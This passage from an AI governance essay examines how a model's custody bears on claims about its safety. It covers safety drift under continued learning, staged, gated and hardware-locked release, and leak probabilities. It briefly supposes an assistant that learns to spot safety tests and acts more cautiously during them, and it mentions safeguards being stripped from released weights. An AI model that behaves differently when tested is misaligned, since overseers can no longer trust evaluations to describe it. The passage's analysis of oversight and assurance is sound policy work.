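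The post describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses, and many turn out to have legitimate reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one. After six months the test results no longer describe the model, even though the developer never lost custody and nobody attacked the system.

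Here a result decays under custody. Suppose that the assistant starts by refusing 95% of harmful requests and that each weekly update reduces the rate by a hundredth of its current value. After 26 weeks the rate is

95% × 0.99²⁶ ≈ 73%.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a limit on how far a model may drift before someone has to test it again. With a limit of 90%, this assistant would need a new test in the sixth week. The initiative also suggests logging what the model learned and separating the parts that carry its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. It considers none of these measures fully developed.

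If a model learns from its conversations, frequent testing may make it better at passing the tests. A developer with custody could reduce this problem by testing a duplicate and then deleting it. The developer could also return the model to an earlier version, but could not do this for copies that strangers have allowed to drift.

### Staged, gated and locked release

For models whose risks are tolerable only with extra protection, Tse and colleagues recommend several arrangements between pure hosting and public download. They say these preserve many of the benefits of openness without the full risk. The developer retains much more custody in some of these arrangements than in others.

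In a *staged release*, the developer widens access step by step. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way, which gave it time to find faults but did not make the model's refusals last longer after the final stage. Soon after Z.AI published the weights, the Palo Alto start-up was selling access to a version without most of the safeguards.

A *gated download* gives the file only to approved users. The developer knows who has a copy and can bind them by contract, but each recipient can modify the model in private, and any of them can leak it. If *n* recipients each have a yearly chance *s* of losing or sharing the file, independently of one another, the chance that it has not escaped after *t* years is

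(1 − *s*)^(*nt*).

If each of 50 recipients has an independent 1% yearly risk of leaking the weights, the chance that no copy has leaked is 61% after one year and 22% after three. With a single holder at the same yearly risk, the chance is still 97% after three years. A developer might mark each copy to trace leaks, but Tse and colleagues say such marks are harder to sustain when people hold the weights themselves.

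Developers could also distribute the weights encrypted so that only approved chips can decrypt and run them. A hospital or a government could then run the model in its own building without being able to alter it. The developer would keep custody even if the encrypted file were widely available. Baker and colleagues think such a scheme might even let inspectors verify that a leading model remains contained and that they know of all its uses.

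Scher and Thiergart warn that the chips may not be secure enough. The protection would depend on the weakest approved chip, because a single decrypted copy could be shared like any other file. They also suggest a less developed alternative, in which a small part of the model, such as one layer, runs in a monitored data centre and the rest can run anywhere. This resembles the split deployment that Casper described, and it works only if nobody can reconstruct the missing part.

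*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes letting the weights circulate freely and relying on controls in the computing hardware. But people already own many chips without such controls, and the paper lists older hardware among the problems of transition. Scher and Thiergart estimate that applying restrictions to nearly all AI chips would take two to six years. The approach could work for a model that needs a rack of specialised machines, but it offers little for one that fits on a gaming graphics card.

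### Which claims need custody

The four claims that a model's testers might make depend on custody in different ways. For the claims about identity and behaviour, it also matters whether the claim covers one copy of the model or all copies.

| Claim | Is custody necessary? | Is custody sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: this file is the tested one | No. Anyone with the file can compare digests | No. The holder may keep the tested file and run another |
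| Identity: every copy in use is the tested one | Yes | No. It also takes proof from the machines that run the model |
| Behaviour: every copy refuses harmful requests | Yes, with today's safeguards | No. The holder, its customers or continued learning may change the model |
| Behaviour: most copies refuse | Probably not, since most users don't modify a model | No, for the same reasons |
| Missing capability | No, if the model never learned the subject and attempts to teach it have failed | No. The test may have missed the capability, and a customer may add it |
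| Worst case within a stated budget | No. The claim already allows for an attacker who has the weights | No. It depends on how well the testers simulated the attacker |

Claims that cover every copy of a model therefore require custody, but custody alone does not establish any of them. Digests, tests for missing capabilities and worst-case tests are useful even without custody. Custody is also one of the harder things to verify, because the inspector has to show that no other copy exists.

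A developer that never intends to publish its weights can reasonably skip the worst-case test and check only the versions in *S*, which its service allows, as long as it keeps custody of the weights. If someone steals them, the relevant set becomes *T(w, B)*, and the budget *B* may be a government's. A developer that wants its assurance to survive a theft needs the same test as one that plans to publish.

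Custody also keeps most outsiders from examining a model's internal workings. Developers already voluntarily give some outside testers access before release, and Seth and Sankarapu want that access to include evidence from inside the model. Auditors could examine that evidence in a secure facility that both sides trust, without the developer having to hand over the weights.
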